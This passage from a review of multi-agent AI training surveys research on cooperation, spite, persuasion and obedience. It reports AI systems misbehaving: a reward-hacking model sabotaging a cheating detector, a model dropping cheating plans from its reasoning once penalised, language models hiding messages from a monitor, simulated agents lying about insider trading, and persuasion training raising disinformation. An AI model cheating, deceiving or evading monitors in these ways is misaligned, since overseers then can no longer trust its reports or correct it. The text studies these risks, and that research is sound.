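Much useful work is harder to see than a contribution to a shared fund. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) designed a game in which two agents each choose from a list with one secretly unsafe option. Only the other agent can look up which option is unsafe. An agent that does so loses 0.10 points and gives up a small job of its own worth 0.35, but can then post an anonymous warning. If both agents do the lookup and use each other's warnings, each earns a net 0.55 points, compared with 0.35 if both do their own jobs.

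To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script and varied the share α of the team's bonus that went to the agent. If k is the price of a lookup, helping pays when

α > 0.35 + k.

When looking up the answer deducts 0.10 points, an agent needs at least 45 per cent of the bonus to break even. GPT-5.6 Sol switched choices almost exactly where the formula predicts. Claude Fable 5 looked up the answer in 98 per cent of the cases where doing so lost it points, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46 per cent. All three could correctly identify which choice earned more points. In their explanations, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and mentioned keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

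That looks like a value, since the help continued when it no longer brought a benefit, but it may be narrower than concern for a partner. Fable's willingness to help may depend on whether the help is sure to work. In the scripted version, looking up the answer always led to success. In the full game with a live partner, success was not guaranteed, and Fable looked up the answer only 6 per cent of the time at a price of 0.15 and never at 0.40, even though the team would have gained at the lower price.

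Malenfant then used several methods to improve the agents, including GEPA, in which a model rewrites its own instructions after seeing its score, without changes to its neural network. GEPA raised the success rate of the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22 to 100 per cent, while lookups fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. The most attractive option in the training games was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5 per cent, and when the least attractive option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

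These agents had stopped needing each other, although anyone who looked only at the team's score would have concluded that they had learned to cooperate. When the training method instead gave credit for the difference a lookup made, agents kept looking things up under all three arrangements, but the smaller models still had trouble using what they were told.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

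Sellers and politicians succeed when people prefer them to their competitors, so their work is a natural case of relative scoring. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The model then trained on the version that most of them preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful.

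Another model, GPT-4o, checked messages about products, candidates and news events that had not appeared in training. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with the audience's thoughts.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
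| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts about news | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was Llama's disinformation about news, which fell by more than a quarter even though its posts became more popular. Some of the large percentage increases started from low rates. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189 per cent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

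The training made messages more persuasive to real people as well as simulated ones. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of Llama's pitches, the participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. It is less clear that dishonesty persuaded anyone. Qwen's misrepresentations rose by about 40 to 57 per cent, depending on the training method, but its pitches beat those it wrote before training only about half the time. Deception is functional only if it benefits the sender, and here it hardly did. The model may simply have become more specific and enthusiastic, and invented details in the process, such as the material of a watch case.

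The design also doesn't show whether competition caused the effect. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check claims against the product description, and they never learned from being misled. As in the theory of cheap talk, a sender can gain from lying as long as receivers don't adapt. A model trained on each customer's separate rating of each pitch might have drifted in the same direction. Comparing the two training methods would show how much of the effect comes from relative scoring and how much from customers believing what they read.

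The new messages were about new products and candidates, but the tasks were the same as in training. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a model that has learned to oversell a watch case would also mislead someone who asked it for medical advice.

### Training in games of bluff

Werewolves is a party game in which a hidden minority tries to avoid detection while the other players question each other and vote. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on this and two similar games. The main model, Qwen3-4B, first learned to imitate the moves of winning players, then learned by reinforcement while controlling one player against a team of copies of a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. The only substantial reward was for winning, with a small penalty for moves the game could not parse.

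Reinforcement learning raised its win rate in the three training games from 57 to 81 per cent. In three hidden-role games it had never played, the rate rose from 40 to 54 per cent. A second run with the same method reached 51 per cent in the new games, but fell back to 38 as training continued. He and colleagues found that training for too long led to formulaic messages and rigid habits.

The results look different when we separate the two sides of the game and include Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent that never appeared in training. These win rates cover all six games.

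| Task and opponent | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden player, familiar opponent | 44% | 61% |
| Finding the hidden player, new opponent | 41% | 57% |
| Staying hidden, familiar opponent | 52% | 74% |
| Staying hidden, new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model became better at detecting deception by any opponent, but its own deception improved only against Gemma, the opponent it had practised on. One likely reason is that it detected deception using general methods. After training, it voted for hidden players more often, checked claims against public evidence and coordinated with its teammates. Its bluffs may have relied more on Gemma's weaknesses, much as the simulated robots' misleading lights worked only because other robots already followed blue light.

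Most of these measurements are of skill. The rules assign a player to the hidden side, so a model that plays the part well may not be inclined to deceive anyone in a different role. To test for that inclination, researchers have to test models outside the games. He and colleagues also used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has an incentive to hide bad news, but they based their main conclusion, that the training encourages generalisable social behaviour, on play in games.

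*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a broader test of cooperation, a contest in which agents entered unfamiliar social situations, such as haggling or organising workers, with partners they had never met. Sometimes most of the participants were agents of the same type, and sometimes an agent was the only one of its type. Contestants could change the software around a language model but not the model itself, and their agents did worst when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Testing a model in such situations before and after it trained on Werewolves would show whether the training had made it better at cooperating or only better at the game.

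### Rewards for moral choices

Developers can also reward good conduct directly. In 2025 Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues published a method for training a language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) summarises as

R = R(game) + α × R(action),

where R(game) is the payoff, R(action) is a moral judgement of the move, and α sets how much the judgement counts. The judgement can follow a rule, for instance against defecting on a partner who has just cooperated, or it can reflect the players' total payoff. In the helping game from the theory section, refusing gains an agent 1 point, so a rule with a penalty of m deters refusal as soon as αm is above 1.

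The trained model carried its behaviour over to other games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that this is weak evidence of a general moral disposition because the new games were so similar to the training game. The objection is fair, since a model could do well in several such games by learning that one kind of move is usually approved. A more informative test would remove the moral reward and give the model a task with no explicit choice to cooperate or defect.

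With supervised training, researchers can aim for a particular motive instead of waiting for one to emerge. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used economists' formulas to calculate what a purely selfish player and a player with Alger and Weibull's partly Kantian preference would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then trained copies of GPT-4o on those choices. But many motives lead to the same moves in a single game, as κ = 0.4 and κ = 0.9 do in the helping game, so the examples cannot determine which one the model acquires.

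*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* rewards the model for its reasoning instead of its move. A second language model scores the reasoning from 0 to 4, based partly on whether it is consistent with a moral rule and whether it supports the action taken. Nobody had checked these scores against human moral judgements. A model trained this way can also learn to write reasoning that the scoring model approves of while its choices depend on something else.

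### How cheating spreads, and how it goes unmentioned

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which describes a model whose misconduct spread from cheating on programming tasks to other situations. The researchers gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early so that the tests appeared to have passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks where such tricks worked.

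The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

In some runs, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated nearly every time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns in pretraining to associate forbidden cheating, but not permitted cheating, with other bad behaviour, because people in human writing who cheat against the rules often do other bad things as well. Rewarding forbidden cheating may therefore strengthen the broader character of someone who behaves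 badly.

An agent trained from scratch could not acquire other vices in this way, because it has never read about cheats. If this explanation is right for language models, training one to bluff in Werewolves should do little harm elsewhere, because the rules allow bluffing. A model rewarded for misleading customers despite instructions to be truthful should be more likely to become dishonest in general. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same bluffing game, tell only one that bluffing is allowed, and compare how honest they are as assistants.

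Penalising a model for revealing misconduct can also teach it to hide the misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning. The simulated robots that stopped lighting up near food were under similar pressure, since in both cases revealing true information put the agent at a disadvantage.

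Training strengthened whatever led to a better score, and leaving out any mention of the cheating was enough to get one, so this does not show that the model intended to conceal anything. Either way, an observer sees no mention of the cheating. Malenfant's evidence that Fable and Opus cared about a partner's safety came partly from their written explanations, and such explanations are weaker evidence if training has ever rewarded a model for what they contain.

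Payne and Alloui-Cros found differences between companies' finished models. Outsiders cannot trace such differences to particular training environments because the companies do not publish those environments.

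## Designing multi-agent training environments

Designers can influence how agents treat each other by changing the environment before training, instead of correcting the agents afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these changes, but others are supported only by a calculation or an argument. Almost all of the evidence concerns behaviour, so a change that makes agents peaceful in training may leave them ready to attack as soon as attacking benefits them.

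### Absolute or relative scores

Scoring each agent on its own total is the safer default, because relative scoring in very small groups rewards agents for harming rivals even when this lowers their own totals. The evidence is mainly mathematical, and researchers have hardly tested whether agents trained on relative scores remain more hostile once the scoring changes.

Absolute scores are hard to interpret. A harvest of 300 apples means little to someone who doesn't know how rich the orchard was, so people who compare agents usually rank them. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld suggests a way to rank agents without encouraging spite, for tournaments in which people submit strategies that play each other. Paying entrants in proportion to their points would avoid spite, but it would pay people merely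 for entering, and prestige would still go to whoever came first.

Suppose that players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma occasionally get a chance to deduct 100 points from an opponent's score without changing their own and without the opponent finding out. A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to do this, but one that cares about its rank will always do it, and would even give up a few points for the chance, because the opponent may drop below it.

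Oesterheld's solution is to split the entrants at random into groups A and B. Everyone in A plays everyone in B, but the organisers rank players only within their own group. Players are never ranked against their opponents, so harming an opponent brings no advantage.

The split makes the results less precise. With 40 entrants, each plays 20 opponents instead of 39, which increases the uncertainty in its average score by about 40 per cent if opponents vary independently. If the organisers publish the strategies, outsiders can also undo the split by running an ordinary tournament with them, and if that ranking brings prestige, spite becomes advantageous again. Publishing only the rankings would make this harder, but it would hide how close the runners-up were. Even with the split, rankings still reward gambles, since a small chance of first place may be worth more than a reliable tenth place.

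Oesterheld thinks spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves. It matters more in complex games, in small tournaments, and when two leading contenders can recognise each other.

The same method could work in training, where designers choose which agents to copy. A ten-player game would need ten pools of agents, one for each player position, and designers would rank agents only within their own pool.

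### The share of zero-sum tasks

Macé and colleagues propose changes to the scoring and the tasks. Besides selecting agents on absolute performance, designers could give them some reward for benefiting others. They could also search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour there. Designers could replace zero-sum games with others that teach the same skills, and remove games like Chicken, which reward aggression. When agents learn by imitation, designers could filter the examples and tell human demonstrators how to behave. Macé and colleagues would keep zero-sum games that serve a safety purpose, such as debates in which AI systems expose each other's errors.

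They support these changes with arguments instead of experiments, so they can't say what share of zero-sum tasks is safe. If early training matters most, the changes help only when designers can predict which motives an environment produces and how those motives develop into a final goal. Macé and colleagues suggest testing this by designing environments meant to produce a particular motive and seeing whether agents generalise as predicted.

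Macé and colleagues suggest that competition between groups over scarce resources could produce spite towards outsiders. A designer who uses team contests could reduce this risk by reshuffling the teams often, so that no agent is always an opponent, though agents might then learn less about long-term teamwork.

Rewarding agents for each other's success can also make learning harder. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports that versions of its agents trained on shared rewards scored lower on average than selfish versions. But in the cleaning game, only the versions with shared rewards did significantly better than agents acting at random.

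### Scarcity

Direct experiments, such as those using the game Gathering, link scarcity to aggression. But agents that never run short of apples have no reason to learn restraint, so adding more apples may just postpone the conflict until the agents are skilled enough to take them all.

It is probably better to vary the food supply between episodes and include some shortages. Designers can also make food hard to find without making agents compete for it, for example by having each agent eat a different fruit. These agents would learn to search and plan but would learn nothing about sharing.

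### Repetition and the choice of partners

Repeated meetings help only if agents can respond to what their partners did. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied learners that can't, because each one's policy is just a probability of cooperating. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. If pairs always stay together, or always split up, the population ends up defecting. If pairs stay together only when both have cooperated, cooperation increases in a two-round game when

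b × (variance of cooperation rates in the population) > 2c.

An agent that cooperates keeps a cooperative partner, which is worth more when partners differ widely. The variance can't exceed 1/4, so b must be more than eight times c. Russell and colleagues say four times, but their formula gives eight. Longer games make the condition easier to meet. Copies of a single agent have no variance, so partner choice has no effect on them. Even in a varied population, the effect stops before everyone cooperates, because agents become more alike as cooperation spreads.

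Keeping only defecting pairs together works just as well over two rounds, since it stops defectors from meeting anyone else.

Giving agents fixed neighbours is a less reliable way to produce cooperation. According to *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), placing reinforcement learners on a network left cooperation below 25 per cent, even in a mild social dilemma. Agents cooperated when they learned to assign each other reputations that affected their rewards.

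To cooperate, agents also have to care about later rounds. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners come to cooperate. They do so when they value the future above short-term temptation. Patience alone isn't enough, since patient agents in Gathering were more aggressive.

Partner choice also has a drawback, because agents that can always leave get little practice at repairing a relationship or dealing with a partner they can't avoid.

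### Variety of partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents with memory on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In half the games, the partner was another learner. In the rest, the partner followed a random strategy defined by how likely it was to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

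These agents learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting, as did agents that were told at the start who their partner was. Weis and colleagues explain the difference in three steps:

1. Varied partners teach an agent to work out whom it is facing and adapt during the game.
2. A partner can exploit an agent that adapts, by making cooperation its best response to unfair treatment.
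3. When two agents both try to do this to each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

They confirmed the second step by freezing an adaptable agent and training another against it. The new agent learned to extort cooperation and took more than its share of the reward. The variety that leads to cooperation can therefore also make an agent exploitable, at least by partners that keep learning after it has stopped. The resulting cooperation also comes from mutual pressure, with no sign that either agent cares about the other.

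### Visibility of actions

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of five people play the cleaning game described earlier. The groups succeeded when players could identify one another and track contributions, but failed when everyone was anonymous. Simulated agents showed the same difference. Both the people and the agents took turns cleaning.

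The researchers gave the agents an inner reward that penalized them for contributing less than the group average and, less heavily, for being exploited. Visibility may have little effect on agents without this inner reward unless others respond to what they see.

Identification helped in the cleaning game, where players could see what each of the others had done. But it led to defection in Weis and colleagues' experiment, where agents learned at the start what kind of partner they had and so no longer needed to find out by interacting. Designers should therefore probably reveal a partner's past actions but not its type.

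Training agents under constant observation could teach them to behave well only when someone is watching. Including some unobserved episodes would reveal this, but may also make harmful behaviour more common if it earns reward in those episodes.

### Who may punish, and how hard

Perolat and colleagues' agents could remove rivals with a beam, which helped them preserve their orchard. But removing a rival also leaves more food for the shooter, so it has a selfish reason to fire at anyone. An enforcer is safer if it gains nothing from removing others, although it then needs some other reason to act.

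Penalties can also start mild. In a berry game in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit within 50 steps removes the agent for another 25 and deducts 10 points from its score. If no second hit comes, the mark fades. This gives an offender a chance to stop, but it is an open question whether it produces milder agents than a single harsh penalty.

To correct extreme threats that agents never have to carry out, a designer could make agents occasionally misfire at random, so that excessive revenge happens and lowers the avenger's own score. This would reduce the harvest somewhat and could start feuds among agents that don't forgive mistakes.

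### Training agents to obey

Ngo's essay series *Shaping safer goals* considers agents that become generally intelligent in large simulated worlds. Ngo describes its proposals as speculative brainstorming and isn't confident in any of them.

The simplest proposal, in *Multi-agent safety*, is to have people or their avatars give agents instructions in the simulated world, and to reward the agents heavily for obeying and penalize them heavily for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that obedience is the only motive that consistently earns reward. Some could even be instructions people would never give in real life.

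Ngo also suggests encouraging obedience by giving agents specialised roles. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task that it can't do alone. A worker shares the planner's reward but receives only short commands from the planner. The instructions change during the episode, so the worker has to keep listening. The worker also trains with many planners so that it doesn't learn to obey just one.

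The worker should also see less of the world than the planner. Suppose only one of two paths leads to food, and the planner picks it 90 per cent of the time and the worker 60 per cent. If their errors are independent, the planner is right in 86 per cent of their disagreements, so the worker should obey. But if the worker were right 95 per cent of the time, the planner would be right in only 32 per cent of disagreements, and the worker would earn more by disobeying. This is a serious limitation, because people most need obedience from systems that know more than they do.

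Ngo thinks it would also help if agents got most of their knowledge from others, for example through a permanent written record, and if tasks required large-scale coordination, so that acting alone achieved little.

In *Obedience-based Multi-Agent Cooperation for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Gupta (2020) had agents send each other commands at every step. Agents earned an intrinsic reward for following the commands they received and for giving commands that others followed. This improved coordination in social dilemmas, but the agents obeyed each other rather than people, and they were rewarded directly for obeying.

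One objection from readers of Ngo's essay was that agents may obey only as a means to survive. If disobedient agents die in the simulation, selection may favour agents that want to live and know the rules, and these would have no reason to obey once they left the simulation. Another reader compared this with Ngo's example of the chief executive. It is easier for an agent that already wants resources to learn that obeying helps it get them than to learn to value obedience.

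Ngo replied that obedience training would come much earlier than training for a job, perhaps 20 per cent of the way through training rather than 99 per cent. Instructions can also conflict with an agent's existing motives more directly than an executive's work can. Ngo agreed that the concern remains. Early training leaves less time for other motives to form, but an agent that obeys to protect its long-term interests could follow even instructions that conflict with its immediate wishes.

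One reader pointed out that agents may also obey only the letter of a command. If a program scores jumping by time off the ground, they may climb trees or leap off cliffs. Ngo answered that obedience should mean following the spirit of an instruction. That clarifies the aim, but designers still need a way to score it. The reader also pointed out that an agent could imitate the human voice and shout "bring food". Others would then learn to distrust any command that didn't have exactly the usual form.

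Ngo also worries that agents might learn to obey other simulated agents but not people, and suggests varied training that sometimes involves real people.

### Competition first, safer tasks later

Removing competition may make agents less capable. AlphaGo relied on self-play to master Go, and simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools because their opponents kept improving.

Ngo proposes using competition early and then moving agents to safer settings as they become more capable. The agents would start in competitive worlds with many other agents, then move to broad tasks in large simulations, then to narrower tasks such as games, and finally to answering questions. They would train at each stage until they reached a certain level of ability.

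The plan to start agents in competitive settings and later move them to safer ones assumes that safer settings are difficult mainly for agents early in training. Ngo argues that a capable agent explores efficiently and that language tasks can be made as hard as necessary. But language models became highly capable even though they began with text, so a competitive start may be unnecessary.

The other assumption is that agents don't keep harmful motives from the competitive stage. This assumption conflicts with Ngo's own argument about entrenched motives. Ngo acknowledges the uncertainty and suggests finding and removing the parts of the network responsible for pursuing goals before the next stage. That would require a way to separate those parts from the agent's general knowledge.

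A more cautious approach would keep the difficulty but change who benefits from a rival's failure. Designers could use harder maps, more varied partners, or contests in which agents never compete for rank with those they meet. They could then compare these agents with agents trained in ordinary competition to measure any loss of skill.

### A worked redesign

In an example with invented numbers, ten agents share an orchard and have learned to shoot each other constantly. A hit removes the target for 25 steps, during which it would have picked 5 apples. The shooter picks 1 of these apples and the other eight agents pick 4 between them, but the shooter also picks 0.5 fewer apples because of the time it spends aiming. An agent's score is its own harvest minus the average harvest of the other nine. A hit raises the shooter's harvest by 0.5 and lowers the others' total by 1, or their average by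 0.11, so the shooter's score rises by 0.61.

A third of the training episodes are duels between two agents. Partners change after every episode, every partner is also learning, and agents cannot tell who fired. The designer changes one thing at a time and trains new agents from scratch, ideally in about ten separate runs. The main measurement is hits per opportunity, where an opportunity is a step with a rival in range.

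| Change | Gain in score from a hit | Prediction | Also measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.61 | constant shooting | |
| Score each agent's own harvest | +0.50 | slightly less shooting | hits that bring the shooter no apples |
| Grow more apples than ten agents can pick | +0.06 | much less shooting | how soon it returns when apples are scarce |
| Replace removal with a fine of 3 | −0.17 | almost no shooting | whether the orchard lasts |
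| Remove the duels | +0.61 | less shooting early on, perhaps not later | hits throughout training |
| Keep the same ten together, with memory | +0.61 − 5.5 × added risk of a return hit | less shooting if the added risk exceeds 11 points | whether agents target those that hit them |
| Mark agents that fire | the same formula | less shooting if others punish marked agents | hits with and without witnesses |
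| Add partners with fixed strategies | depends on the partner | fewer hits on partners that fire back, more on those that don't | hits on each kind of partner |

The figure of 5.5 is the shooter's loss relative to the other agents from a return hit, since it loses 5 apples while the average of the others rises by 0.5. Return hits deter attacks only if attacking increases an agent's own risk of being hit. Constant shooting at everyone would deter nobody, because agents would be hit whatever they did.

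Absolute scoring alone barely helps, because in a group of ten the main reason to shoot is to get the target's apples. Plentiful apples alone leave a small incentive to shoot, since a hit still lowers the others' average. With both changes, a hit lowers the shooter's score by 0.5. The designer should therefore test promising combinations as well as single changes. With relative scoring, fining the target more than 4.5 would make shooting worthwhile even when apples are plentiful.

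Training should continue long after behaviour seems to have settled, in case the agents rediscover shooting, as Perolat and colleagues' did.

### Testing the result

*Melting Pot 2.0* offers more than 50 environments and over 250 test scenarios. Agents may train in an environment without limit, but they first meet a scenario's other players during the test. The agents under test are "residents" if they outnumber these unfamiliar players and "visitors" if they are outnumbered. In one scenario, four visitors that prefer red berries join twelve players that plant green ones, and the visitors do best by following the local custom.

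The main score is the average reward of the agents under test. They could raise it by exploiting the strangers, so the researchers suggest also measuring how the strangers fare. To test a redesigned forager, a designer could place it among nine strangers that never shoot, then replace it with an agent known to be peaceful and compare the strangers' harvests.

High scores can also come from general skill. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 unseen *Melting Pot* scenarios. They recorded which of seven cooperative abilities, such as reciprocity or following conventions, each scenario required. Their model predicts an agent's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each ability. If the scenario requires the ability, the number is the agent's level of that ability. Otherwise, it is a base rate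 that reflects how well the agent does when the ability is not required.

Suppose agent A has a base rate of 0.95 but a reciprocity of only 0.4, while agent B has a base rate of 0.85 and a reciprocity of 0.8. If a scenario requires none of the abilities, the model predicts 0.70 for A and 0.32 for B. If it requires reciprocity, the model predicts about 0.30 for both. A would win most contests even though B is better at reciprocity.

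The results showed a similar pattern. Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winning team had reportedly written rules by hand for particular environments. The estimates for individual abilities are uncertain because some abilities were required in only a few scenarios and the model predicted several entries poorly.

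The foragers also need to be tested in an unfamiliar dilemma and without incentives for restraint. For the first test, a designer could put them in the cleaning game, after checking in a separate trial that they can learn to clean when rewarded for it. For the second, the designer could switch off learning and restore the original rules, under which a hit raises the score by 0.61. The agents must detect that shooting raises the score again and still be able to aim. If they still don't shoot, their restraint no longer depends on the incentives that produced it.

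The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends testing language models for one property at a time, such as altruism or willingness to keep commitments, across many different tasks. Classic games probably appear in the models' training data, and small changes in wording can alter how the models play. Designers would also need to show that each property leads to better outcomes when agents interact.

Averages can hide exploitation. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes groups of five language models that made public announcements before playing. Models from different companies interpreted the announcements differently, so some earned more than others from the start, and the gap remained after ten rounds. Evaluators should therefore report each agent's earnings as well as the group's total.

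### Exploitation and collusion

An agent that learns to be generous in a friendly environment may be easy to exploit elsewhere. Macé and colleagues consider the related worry that less spiteful AI systems would get worse deals from hostile ones. They expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful a system is or may already be committed to their own strategy. Their argument is weaker when agents meet repeatedly and can learn how others behave.

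The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* points out that most people and companies would rather have an assistant that protects their interests than one that always puts the common good first, so a cooperative disposition could disappear after training if developers copy whatever sells. Dispositions can also affect how well cooperation survives selection. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes let successful strategies pass between generations of language models in a repeated social dilemma. Cooperation stayed at about 80 to 90 per cent among copies of Claude, but declined from about 70 per cent among copies of GPT-4.

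Designers can include exploiters among the training partners and check that agents stop cooperating with them but resume if the exploiters stop exploiting others. Such agents would be harder to exploit, though their cooperation would look more like a way to get something in return than something they value for its own sake.

Successful cooperation can harm people outside the group. Assad and colleagues (2020) studied German petrol stations after many began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm designed to increase profit may learn that undercutting a rival only starts a price war.

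Collusion could also weaken safety measures that rely on one AI system to check another. Motwani and colleagues (2024) asked language models to hide messages in innocent-looking text while another model monitored them. GPT-4, now an old model, succeeded 26 per cent of the time. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reports that, in a simulation, groups of language models were more likely than single models to trade on inside information and lie about it. General honesty training that hadn't covered insider trading reduced the problem, though an automated judge decided what counted as deception.

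Training environments should include outsiders whom the group could gain by harming, and designers should measure how those outsiders fare. A group that steals apples from its neighbours and then shares them fairly would do well on measures that cover only its members. Subtracting the outsiders' losses from the agents' reward would discourage this, but the agents might then learn to hide the losses, so designers also need measurements that are not used in training.
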